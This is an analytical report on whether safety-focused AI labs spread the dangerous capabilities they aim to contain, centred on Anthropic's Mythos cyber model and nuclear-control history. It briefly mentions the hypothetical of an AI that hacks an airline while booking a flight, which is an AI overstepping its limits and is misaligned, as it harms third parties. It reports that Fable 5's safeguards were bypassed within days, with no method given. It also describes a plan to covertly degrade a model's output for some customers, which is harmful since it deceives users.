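# Do safety-oriented institutions that build dangerous capabilities spread the technology they are meant to control?

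## What a safety mandate, a dangerous capability and proliferation mean

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided against a general release. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations, most of them makers of software on which much of the world depends, so that they could look for flaws in their code before attackers had a comparable tool. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) and other press accounts reported that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, gives a narrower reason, attributing the decision largely to the model's skill in cybersecurity. It adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous models, did not require the company to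 withhold the model.

Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "an AI safety and research company". Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* summarises the company's founding thesis as the idea that a safety-focused laboratory should be the first to encounter the most dangerous capabilities, so that it can lead efforts to contain them. The newsletter column calls the premise behind the April announcement "deeply uncomfortable", since it implies that the only protection against dangerous models is to build them first. The column's author discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic.

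The practice is older than AI: nuclear weapons laboratories, biodefence programmes and intelligence agencies have all made dangerous things in the name of protecting people from them. Critics argue that this undermines the protection, because what these institutions build spreads to the people they were supposed to guard against. Defenders answer that somebody else would have built it anyway, and that protection requires having it first. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what "spread" means, and the word covers at least four things.

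### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that can carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. Given a program's code and a short instruction to find a security flaw, it reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, runs it to test the guess, and writes a report with a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, and finished a 32-step simulated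 attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. Anthropic shared the model through a programme, also called Project Glasswing, that had twelve launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself) and gave access to more than 40 further organisations. The programme offered up to $100 million in usage credits and restricted use to cybersecurity. Early evidence of its effect is mixed. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with access more than doubled the flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a researcher's count of only 217 public fixes after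 seven months.

A company that announces a model too powerful to sell is also advertising. Willison (2026), an independent developer, made that point in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* but still thought the caution was warranted. Willison traced one of the advertised finds, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, to OpenBSD's public record of repairs. The record confirms that the flaw existed and was fixed, but not how much of the work the model did alone. The British tests are better evidence of that.

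### Who counts as a safety-oriented institution

A safety-oriented institution is a body, such as a company, agency or public institute, whose stated purpose includes preventing harm from a technology. The definition depends only on that stated purpose, so it includes bodies that fail to prevent harm or that also have other motives.

Such bodies differ in what they do about the danger. Anthropic builds AI models. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, only test models that others build, using tests such as the simulated corporate network. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time. More access improves the tests without making the model more capable, but it also puts the model within reach of one more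 organisation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a regulator that licenses civilian reactors but does not build them. Until Congress broke it up in 1974, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated that same industry.

Anthropic is moving toward the mixed kind. It tests its own models, and since spring 2026 it has also decided which outsiders may use their cyber abilities. It first did this through Project Glasswing and a separate verification programme, then combined the two in October into a single three-tier programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company reviews applicants for the top tier together with the US government. The programme is something like a licensing office, except that a private firm runs it and also sells the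 product.

The critics' charge concerns institutions that build dangerous capabilities, whether or not they also do other work. Institutions that only test or regulate are a useful comparison because they show that a safety mandate does not by itself require building such a capability. They also depend on someone else having built one or being about to.

### Dangerous capabilities and dual use

A dangerous capability is something a system or organism can do that would allow serious harm in the wrong hands. Examples are a virus's ability to pass unusually easily between people and an AI model's ability to find and exploit software flaws unaided. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not aim for the latter skill, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.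 If this account is right, a laboratory cannot simply leave the skill out while making a model better at programming. It can only try to restrain the skill afterwards or limit who can use it.

Capabilities of this sort are dual use, meaning the same ability can be used to protect and to attack. Take a mail server that miscounts the length of certain incoming messages. A defender and an attacker look for this mistake in the same way. They read the code, guess where it breaks, send a malformed message and watch for a crash. A repeatable crash proves to the server's maintainers that the flaw is real, and it is also a starting point for an exploit. Their work differs only after that, when the defender needs a patch (a correction to the code) that every user then has to install, while the attacker needs only one machine that remains unpatched.

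Carlini and colleagues accept that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. But the two skills need not develop together. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was far better at finding flaws than at using them. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. So for a while, a model could favour defenders because it was bad at turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and gives this as the reason the company blocks most cybersecurity work in the models it sells to everyone.

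The word "zero-day" causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings. Anthropic uses it for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, so its "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" are newly found flaws. Mosk uses it only for flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became publicly known. This report uses the narrower sense, because finding a flaw that nobody has used yet is very different from finding one that is already doing damage.

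### Weights, hosted access and distillation

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most customers instead have hosted access, which means they send text to machines under the developer's control and get a reply without receiving the weights. The developer can log the traffic, refuse some requests and close an account.

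Controlled release means giving a capability to chosen users, or in stages, while the developer can still monitor and withdraw it. Hosted access makes this practical, and what a user can do then depends on permission as much as on the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, has relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. OpenAI was by then vetting security researchers under a similar two-tier system, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

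A test described by Help Net Security shows how much permission can matter. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the same underlying model, 4 attempts succeeded at the lowest tier of access and 34 at the middle tier. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and a fixed set of exercises is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop a patient attacker who keeps rewording the request.

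An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall the copies. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), once the weights are public the developer loses, among other things, the ability to monitor use and push safety updates. Downloaded copies keep any refusals the developer trained into the model, but a skilled user can remove them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that such default safeguards still have some value because they can deter casual misusers.

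Capabilities can spread even when a developer keeps its model's weights in-house. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Hosted access supplies those outputs, so no one has to steal the weights. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that others illicitly distill Claude. Methods can spread too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists algorithmic insights alongside weights as things to secure, and employees can take those insights with them when they leave.

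### Four meanings of "proliferate"

In this report, proliferation means that more actors hold a dangerous capability, or that they hold it sooner. An actor holds a capability if it can use it, and the count excludes the institution that built it. People also use "proliferation" more loosely to cover all four of the following.

| Sense | Example | Proliferation here? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a capability that did not exist | A laboratory trains the first model that can write working exploits unaided | No |
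| Transferring it | A thief copies the weights, or the developer opens an account for a partner | Yes |
| Bringing forward the date at which others have it | A rival sees that the thing is possible and gets there a year sooner than it otherwise would | Yes |
| Making its pursuit respectable | A researcher who would have refused such work accepts it from an employer with a safety mandate | Only if more holders, or earlier ones, result |

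Counting creation as proliferation would settle the dispute by definition, because every institution that built a dangerous capability would also be spreading it. Proliferation still depends on creation, since an institution that never builds a dangerous model has no weights for anyone to steal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* notes that authorities could prevent proliferation by stopping such models from being trained.

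A transfer to a friendly recipient still counts as proliferation. Glasswing gave its partners access to Mythos Preview that they had not had before, which increased the number of holders. The number rose again in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. This definition leaves open whether the transfers did harm, so that harm can be examined separately. The more important distinction is between transfers that can be undone, such as access through an account the developer can close, and those that cannot, such as the theft of a file.

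It is harder to establish whether an institution changed the date at which a capability spread, because that requires knowing what would have happened had the institution not built it. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had told Platformer in April that open-weight models were about six months from catching up at finding bugs. Both are forecasts of a lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a given class of other models. A short lag doesn't show that the first model sped up the others, because it is equally consistent with rivals copying the leader and with rivals being about to get there anyway. When Anthropic wrote in April that such capabilities would soon proliferate "given the rate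 of AI progress", it treated that rate as independent of its own work, whereas critics argue that its work contributes to the rate.

Respectability is the vaguest of the four. If the only protection against a dangerous model is to build it first, then any developer can give that reason, sincerely or not, to recruits, investors and legislators. The effect may be large, but it is at most a cause of proliferation. Anyone who claims that proliferation resulted still has to show that more actors got the capability, or got it sooner.

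When a developer withholds a capability, a substitute is a comparable capability obtained without the developer's permission. Commey lists theft, leakage, distillation, access through intermediaries, independent development, and releases by foreign or rival developers, and assumes that each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time. If the routes are independent, their rates can be added. Suppose theft alone would take an adversary two years on average, and waiting for a rival's release would take one. The rates are 0.5 and 1 per year, which add up to 1.5, so the expected wait is eight months. A single announcement that spurred several rivals at once would break the independence assumption. A substitute also has to be adequate for the task in question. For example, a model may replace Mythos Preview for finding flaws but be useless for breaking into a network on its own.

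A head start is the period in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not. Commey counts a head start as useful only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before an adversary finds a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it to everyone. A firm that has had the model for three months but repaired nothing has not yet benefited. Commey's analysis starts with a laboratory that already has the dangerous model and compares ways of releasing it, so it does not model whether building it helped adversaries get a substitute sooner.

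## The argument premise by premise, and the analogy of the armed guard

The critics' charge comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The institution's work makes a dangerous capability exist, or exist sooner than it otherwise would.
2. What the institution builds reaches others.
3. Those others do more harm with it than the institution's protective use prevents.
4. The institution could pursue its mandate without building the capability.

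So building the capability defeats the mandate.

Most critics press one or two of these premises and take the rest for granted. They also draw conclusions of very different strength.

### What the premises support

Building defeats the mandate if it leaves people in more danger from the technology than they would have faced had the institution not built it. A similar but weaker claim is that building has downsides that the benefits must outweigh. Anthropic can accept the weaker claim and keep building, so it matters which claim a critic has established.

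The weaker claim depends on premise 2 and the safe assumption that some of the new holders will do harm. It doesn't depend on premise 3, because it leaves open how the harms and benefits compare. It doesn't depend on premise 1 either, because earlier development adds to the harm but isn't its only source. If two laboratories reach the same capability on the same day, neither has made it arrive sooner, but a thief can now steal it from two places instead of one.

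The strong claim also needs premise 3, where it is easy to count harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose outsiders would have acquired a capability in 24 months and the institution's work cuts this to 18. Once they have it, they do 10 units of harm a month. The institution is responsible for the six extra months, or 60 units, however long the harm continues afterwards. Building did more good than harm if its protective use prevents 80 units, but defeated the mandate if it prevents only 40. In general, building is self-defeating when *a* × *h* > *p*, where *a* is the number of months by which the institution brought the date forward (the hardest of the three to estimate), *h* is the harm outsiders do per month, and *p* is the harm that protective use prevents.

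The same reasoning applies to the protection the institution provides. If a rival would have built an equivalent model six months later and offered it to the same defenders, the institution can take credit for only six months of protecting them. So if others would have built the model anyway, the institution is responsible for less of the harm and also less of the protection.

An institution that adds more harm than it prevents has failed at its mandate even if it had no other way to pursue it, and it should have closed or never opened. Premise 4 adds an alternative to compare with building. Suppose building prevents 80 units of harm and adds 60, for a net gain of 20. If the same institution could have prevented 30 units by testing other people's models or repairing software with ordinary tools, building was not self-defeating, but it was still the worse choice. A critic with a good case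 for premise 4 can therefore lose the argument over premise 3 and still object to building.

### Who makes the charge, and in what form

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers in 2022 to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell worked on fossil fuel "capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club worked on fossil fuel "safety", and everyone went to the same parties. Alexander wrote that AI safety works like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. He added that insiders would probably answer that building AI and making it safe could be complementary, like building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing. But many safety researchers think the best hope is to delay very powerful AI until somebody knows how to control it, and advancing AI works against that plan.

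The history in Alexander's essay bears on premise 1. He speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders who could check their work without a race. OpenAI's creation then probably started a race against DeepMind. Anthropic began when safety researchers left OpenAI to found a more careful company, and investors persuaded by its safety pitch supplied most of an early $580 million in funding. All three companies had a safety reason for existing, so if this account is right, concern about a technology can increase the number of institutions developing it without any theft or leak. The three foundings are suggestive, but they don't establish how much sooner any capability arrived as a result.

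Alexander nevertheless argues against turning against the companies. He says a campaign to shame them would hurt the ones most responsive to shame and give the lead to developers who care less about safety. He asks whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and he concedes that a longer delay, such as from 2030 to 2060, might change the answer. But he thinks the harm depends on who gets there first as well as when, so a few years' delay could do more harm than good.

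Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) comes closer to the full argument, though it concerns individual researchers. Ellen argues that safety researchers do more harm than good by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Methods for inspecting and steering a model also help the company turn it into a product, and research into a model's dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. A reputation for safety helps the company recruit idealists and lobby politicians. Meanwhile, competition changes the company's priorities, and managers can move safety staff onto other work. As an example of this pressure, Ellen cites Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable.

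This argument relies on plausible mechanisms but includes no measurement of their size. It also creates a problem for the critics, because if safety research itself makes models more capable or easier to sell, premise 1 gets stronger but premise 4 gets weaker. An institution would then have less purely protective work to do instead.

Ellen's readers answered with a version of the replacement argument. One commenter said that if a worried researcher turned down the job, someone less skilled and less worried would take it. A reply from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advertises posts at these companies, said that even non-safety roles there could be the best step for some people. Ellen objected that this treats each vacancy in isolation. She argued that if everyone in the community concerned about AI stopped applying, and said why, the effect would be larger than the combined effect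 of individual refusals. Her objection seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to institutions too. A laboratory that abstains alone can expect a rival to take its place, but we can infer little from that about what would happen if all laboratories abstained together.

Some of the critics' best recent evidence comes from a June 2026 essay that does not take their side, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. He argues that the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities rather than any one model. He emphasises the harness, the ordinary software around a model that decides how to use it and gives it tools such as web search. After Mythos Preview showed what was possible, open-source developers rushed to build harnesses that could steer other models towards similar abilities. Schneier says they largely succeeded. Many people can try, because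 building a harness requires neither vast data nor a data centre. Premise 2 holds here even though no weights were stolen, because the knowledge that such abilities were possible reached others.

But Schneier's emphasis on the trend also counts against premise 1. If another company was about to demonstrate the same thing, the scramble would have started a little later, prompted by a different model. Schneier also does not conclude that building is self-defeating. He expects a ban to produce only a short delay, and he wants public money for open-source models and harnesses that balance capability with safety.

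Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the charge more colourfully in April 2026, in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, was about to drop it on your head, and now offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", but only if they pick you as a customer. In Altman's comparison the customer pays $100 million, whereas Anthropic was giving Glasswing participants usage credits worth that amount.

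Altman, a rival, made a different complaint from the one in the four premises. He accused Anthropic of using fear to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group, while granting that some of the safety concerns were real. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reported that he also said some very dangerous models would need different forms of release, but that OpenAI would lean towards broader ones. His quarrel is therefore about who gets access, since he and Anthropic agree on whether to build.

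The same joke could be made about Altman. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and later compared building it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs. The Straits Times opinion column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* accuses both companies of selling through fear, noting that in 2019 OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. That false alarm is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills a government body has tested.

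Alexander (2026) has since answered the marketing charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Others have given up money over the danger. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably forfeiting millions of dollars, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". This is good evidence of sincerity, but the four premises are not about motive, and a sincere builder can make things worse as easily as a cynical one.

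Some critics do care about motive. Quartz describes Amodei as warning of a gold rush that he is helping to lead. One summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and advises employees to treat Anthropic as a normal laboratory racing on capabilities. If that description is accurate, the charge of self-defeat is weaker, because a company that races like any other may do a great deal of harm without defeating a purpose it seriously pursues.

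### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic gives its shortest answer in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to shape its models' values. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic develops AI despite considering it potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they argue, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

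By calling the decision to build a bet, Askell and colleagues accept that building has a downside, since a bet can lose. They reject the stronger claim on the condition that powerful AI "is coming regardless", and that condition amounts to denying most of premise 1. They also dispute premise 4. They say commercial success lets Anthropic study the most advanced models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Their case is better for research than for influence, because governments and outside experts shape policy without selling a model.

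In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei defends the condition itself, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is too simple and the economic and military rewards are too large, so "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

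"Nearly" is a concession that each company brings the date forward a little, and several companies together may bring it forward a lot. Amodei's essay also proposes a way to change the pace. He wants democracies to slow their authoritarian rivals by a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, and to use the time gained to build more carefully. If that could work, the speed of development depends partly on policies that, as he complains, American policymakers have largely rejected. By the autumn he was calling for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace.

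Anthropic has also stated the critics' worry in its own technical documents. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the report on Claude Fable 5, the public model of June 2026, in which the company says it is concerned about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems that pose similar risks". Anthropic adds that it is unsure how severe the problem is. This admission deserves more weight than a company's praise of itself, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which gave it as a reason for making Fable 5 less useful to people developing competing models.

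### Arming the guard

People often compare the dispute to the question of whether to arm a guard. A household afraid of burglars hires a guard who carries a gun. The gun may keep burglars away, but a burglar may take it, it may go off by accident, or the guard may turn it on the household. Each of these dangers has a counterpart in AI.

After Fable 5 went on sale, someone found a way around its safeguards. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell them from Americans, so it shut out every customer. Stratechery reports that, according to Anthropic, the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. If so, the intruder gained little, but it still took only days for someone to defeat a restriction that the public release depended on.

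In the guard analogy, a misfire corresponds to a model doing damage while carrying out an innocent request. Schneier imagines an AI that is asked to book a flight and hacks the airline because the website lists the flight as sold out. None of the four premises covers this case, because the harm happens without the capability reaching anyone new. The analogy therefore adds a separate charge about the institution's own accidents, which could be true even if the capability never spread.

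Fable 5 is a mild example of the guard turning on the household. Anthropic planned to secretly degrade the model's work for customers who used it to develop large language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon replaced this plan with an openly announced switch to an older model. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, saw the original plan as evidence that the company was able and willing to alter its product silently to pursue its own policy preferences. Customers who depend on a model for protection have reason to worry about that, even if the change affects little traffic.

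The analogy of the armed guard makes premise 2 look weaker than it is, because models can spread in ways that guns can't. A burglar who steals the guard's gun disarms the guard, who will notice, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and anyone with the copy can make more. The guard's enemies also don't learn to make guns from the guard having one, but an AI developer's rivals can learn from its model through distillation, or from a public demonstration that something is feasible.

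The analogy's more serious flaw is that it leaves out premise 1. An ordinary guard buys a gun that the manufacturer would have made anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI make the gun as well as carry it, and the critics want to discuss whether they should have made it.

In other respects the analogy is unfair to the laboratories. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can end everyone's access to it, as Anthropic did in June, but a guard who has lent out a gun cannot disable it. Software flaws that a model helps to repair also stay repaired after the model is gone, whereas a gun protects people only while someone is there to use it.

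The armed guard protects against a burglar, but in Altman's analogy of the bomb and shelter the only threat comes from the seller, as in a protection racket. That analogy would fit Anthropic if nobody else could build a model like Mythos, but Schneier reports that a British group found an OpenAI model, already on public sale, to be just as powerful. Anyone who needed protection from Mythos would therefore have needed it from OpenAI's model too.

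### A guard who invents the first gun

Suppose burglars in a town carry crowbars and nobody has ever made a gun. A guard with a workshop then invents one, just in case. Premise 1 is true here in its strongest form, because the town would have no gun without this guard. Premise 4 is also true, because good locks and a dog can deal with burglars who carry crowbars.

Premise 2 depends on what the guard does with the gun. If the guard keeps it in a drawer and never mentions it, nobody else learns of it, but it doesn't protect the town either. Once the guard uses it for protection, by firing it to scare off a burglar or lending it to the watchmen in the next street, the local blacksmiths learn that such a device works and roughly how. The guard could lend the gun secretly, but secrecy gets harder with every watchman who joins. Project Glasswing had the same difficulty on a larger scale, because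 dozens of organisations could hardly have used Mythos Preview to repair their software without learning what it could do.

Even in this case, premise 3 is not automatically true. If the town has many watchmen, few burglars and honest blacksmiths, the invention may save more people than it hurts. The inventor has a heavy burden of proof, but the strong conclusion still requires an estimate of how people will use the gun.

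Now suppose that every blacksmith in town is already making stronger metal tubes for other purposes, and that a tube becomes a gun once it is strong enough. Mythos Preview is closer to this case, because its dangerous skills came from general improvements rather than special training in hacking, as Platformer also noted. The guard who makes the first gun may now be only a few months ahead of the others, so premise 1 becomes only a claim about when guns appear. But the guard is also a blacksmith who sells tubes for a living and has helped to make them stronger. The important decision came earlier, when someone who feared guns went into the tube business, and Alexander's history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is about that decision.

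### A guard who arms only after the burglars have

In another town the burglars already have guns, and the guard gets one in response. Premise 1 is false here, because the guard hasn't created anything new. Premise 2 matters little, since armed burglars learn nothing from seeing another gun. There is still a small downside, because a thief who had no gun may steal this one. So the weaker claim holds but the strong one fails, unless the guard develops a much better gun than the burglars have and becomes an inventor again.

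Waiting also harms people, even though this guard looks blameless. The guard may not learn that the burglars have guns until they use one, and the household has no comparable protection until the guard catches up. The delay could be longer in software, because an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw may leave few signs.

How much a safety-focused laboratory loses by waiting depends on how quickly it can catch up. If others would build the technology "nearly as fast", as the laboratories argue, then a safety-focused laboratory that let somebody else go first should also be able to follow nearly as fast. Amodei's claim therefore supports being able to build the technology more than it supports building it first.

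However, the critics cannot simply adopt this as their alternative. To produce a gun the morning after the first armed robbery, the guard must already have the workshop, the metal and the skill. Likewise, an AI laboratory that wanted to be a close second would need the chips, the researchers and a model not far behind the leader's. By then it would have built most of what the critics did not want it to build, and thieves and rivals would have nearly as much to gain from it as from the leader.

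## Nuclear, biological and intelligence bodies that built what they guarded against

In early 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs. Its government knew that other countries would learn to make them, and it wanted an international body to prevent an arms race. It had to decide how much nuclear work that body should do itself. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the question to five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. After about seven weeks the consultants proposed that the international body should mine the uranium, make the plutonium and study atomic explosives itself.

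### The case for an inspector that builds

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded that the agency controlling atomic energy had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it. They started from the popular idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to detect violations, but rejected it because peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps. A reactor that supplies heat or power can also make plutonium, so an inspector who visits it learns little about what the owner will do with the plutonium. Inspectors also have to keep up with new science, because they can't look for a factory that uses a uranium enrichment method they have never heard of.

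They doubted that an agency that only did inspections could hire such people, because good scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for signs of bad faith in strangers who resented them. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of one common type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as instruments.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. This would make cheating much easier to spot, because anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority's staff would also recognise new dangers because they would be doing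 the same kind of work as a potential cheat. The consultants included explosives research for this reason. They thought ignorance of what such weapons could become was dangerous, and they wanted the Authority to be the first to know if some new material became usable in a bomb.

The 1946 report contains the best early argument against the critics' fourth premise, that an institution can protect people without building the dangerous thing. But the argument depended on the Authority having a monopoly. Barnard and colleagues called national rivalry the "fatal defect" of the inspection schemes, and they wanted to give the dangerous work to one body so that nobody would compete over it. That makes the report a good precedent for a single international AI laboratory. It is a poor precedent for Anthropic or OpenAI, because an AI company that builds dangerous models to understand them gets the knowledge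 but also adds a competitor.

In the last part of what became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants acknowledged that any plan of international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, because the United States would have to share what it knew. They thought American theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time at all. Acheson's committee estimated the effect of the first disclosures alone, and said that a country able to build a bomb in five years might do so up to a year sooner. So the plan's supporters accepted that knowledge would spread and put a rough upper limit on how much sooner others would have the bomb. Amodei gave no such figure when he said that rivals would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" without his company.

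To guard against theft, the consultants also wanted the Authority to distribute its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning to the other countries, which would still have plants of their own to respond with. This precaution would not work for AI models, because a thief can copy their weights unnoticed.

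### Why nobody tried it

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would begin to destroy its own bombs only after the system was in place. Five days later, the Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban the bomb first and set up controls afterwards.

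The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's version by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

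Baruch's terms made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse, but a gentler offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, quotes the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

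The episode is therefore good evidence that rivals may refuse to hand a dangerous technology to a common guardian, but not evidence about how well such a guardian would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against treating AI as a repeat of the bomb. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI, the knowledge is more widely held, and monitoring other countries is harder. The 1946 plan also relied on rich uranium deposits being rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much ore that controlling the mines was no longer practical. Trying to control AI through advanced chips carries a similar risk that the bottleneck will not last.

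### Atoms for Peace

The United States next tried sharing nuclear technology conditionally. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the Atoms for Peace programme, which would help countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to make weapons. This approach resembles the controlled release of an AI model. Summerscales says the programme backfired, because France, India and Pakistan accepted help with peaceful technology and later built bombs.

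Three examples can't show how often this happens. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) statistically analysed agreements in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or training for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons. He argues that civilian help makes a later weapons programme cheaper, so a government that comes to feel threatened is more tempted to start one. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that ["proliferation-proof" assistance](S8) does not exist.

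In a companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to see why suppliers gave help. He found very little sign that concern about the spread of weapons guided their choices.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked instead at countries that were actually running or building nuclear power stations. Twenty-eight such countries never pursued a bomb. Seventeen countries did pursue one between 1954 and 2009, but only five of them had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a power reactor running by then. Miller also worked out how likely a country was to start a weapons programme in any given year between 1954 and 2000:

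| What counts as an energy programme | Yearly chance with one | Yearly chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

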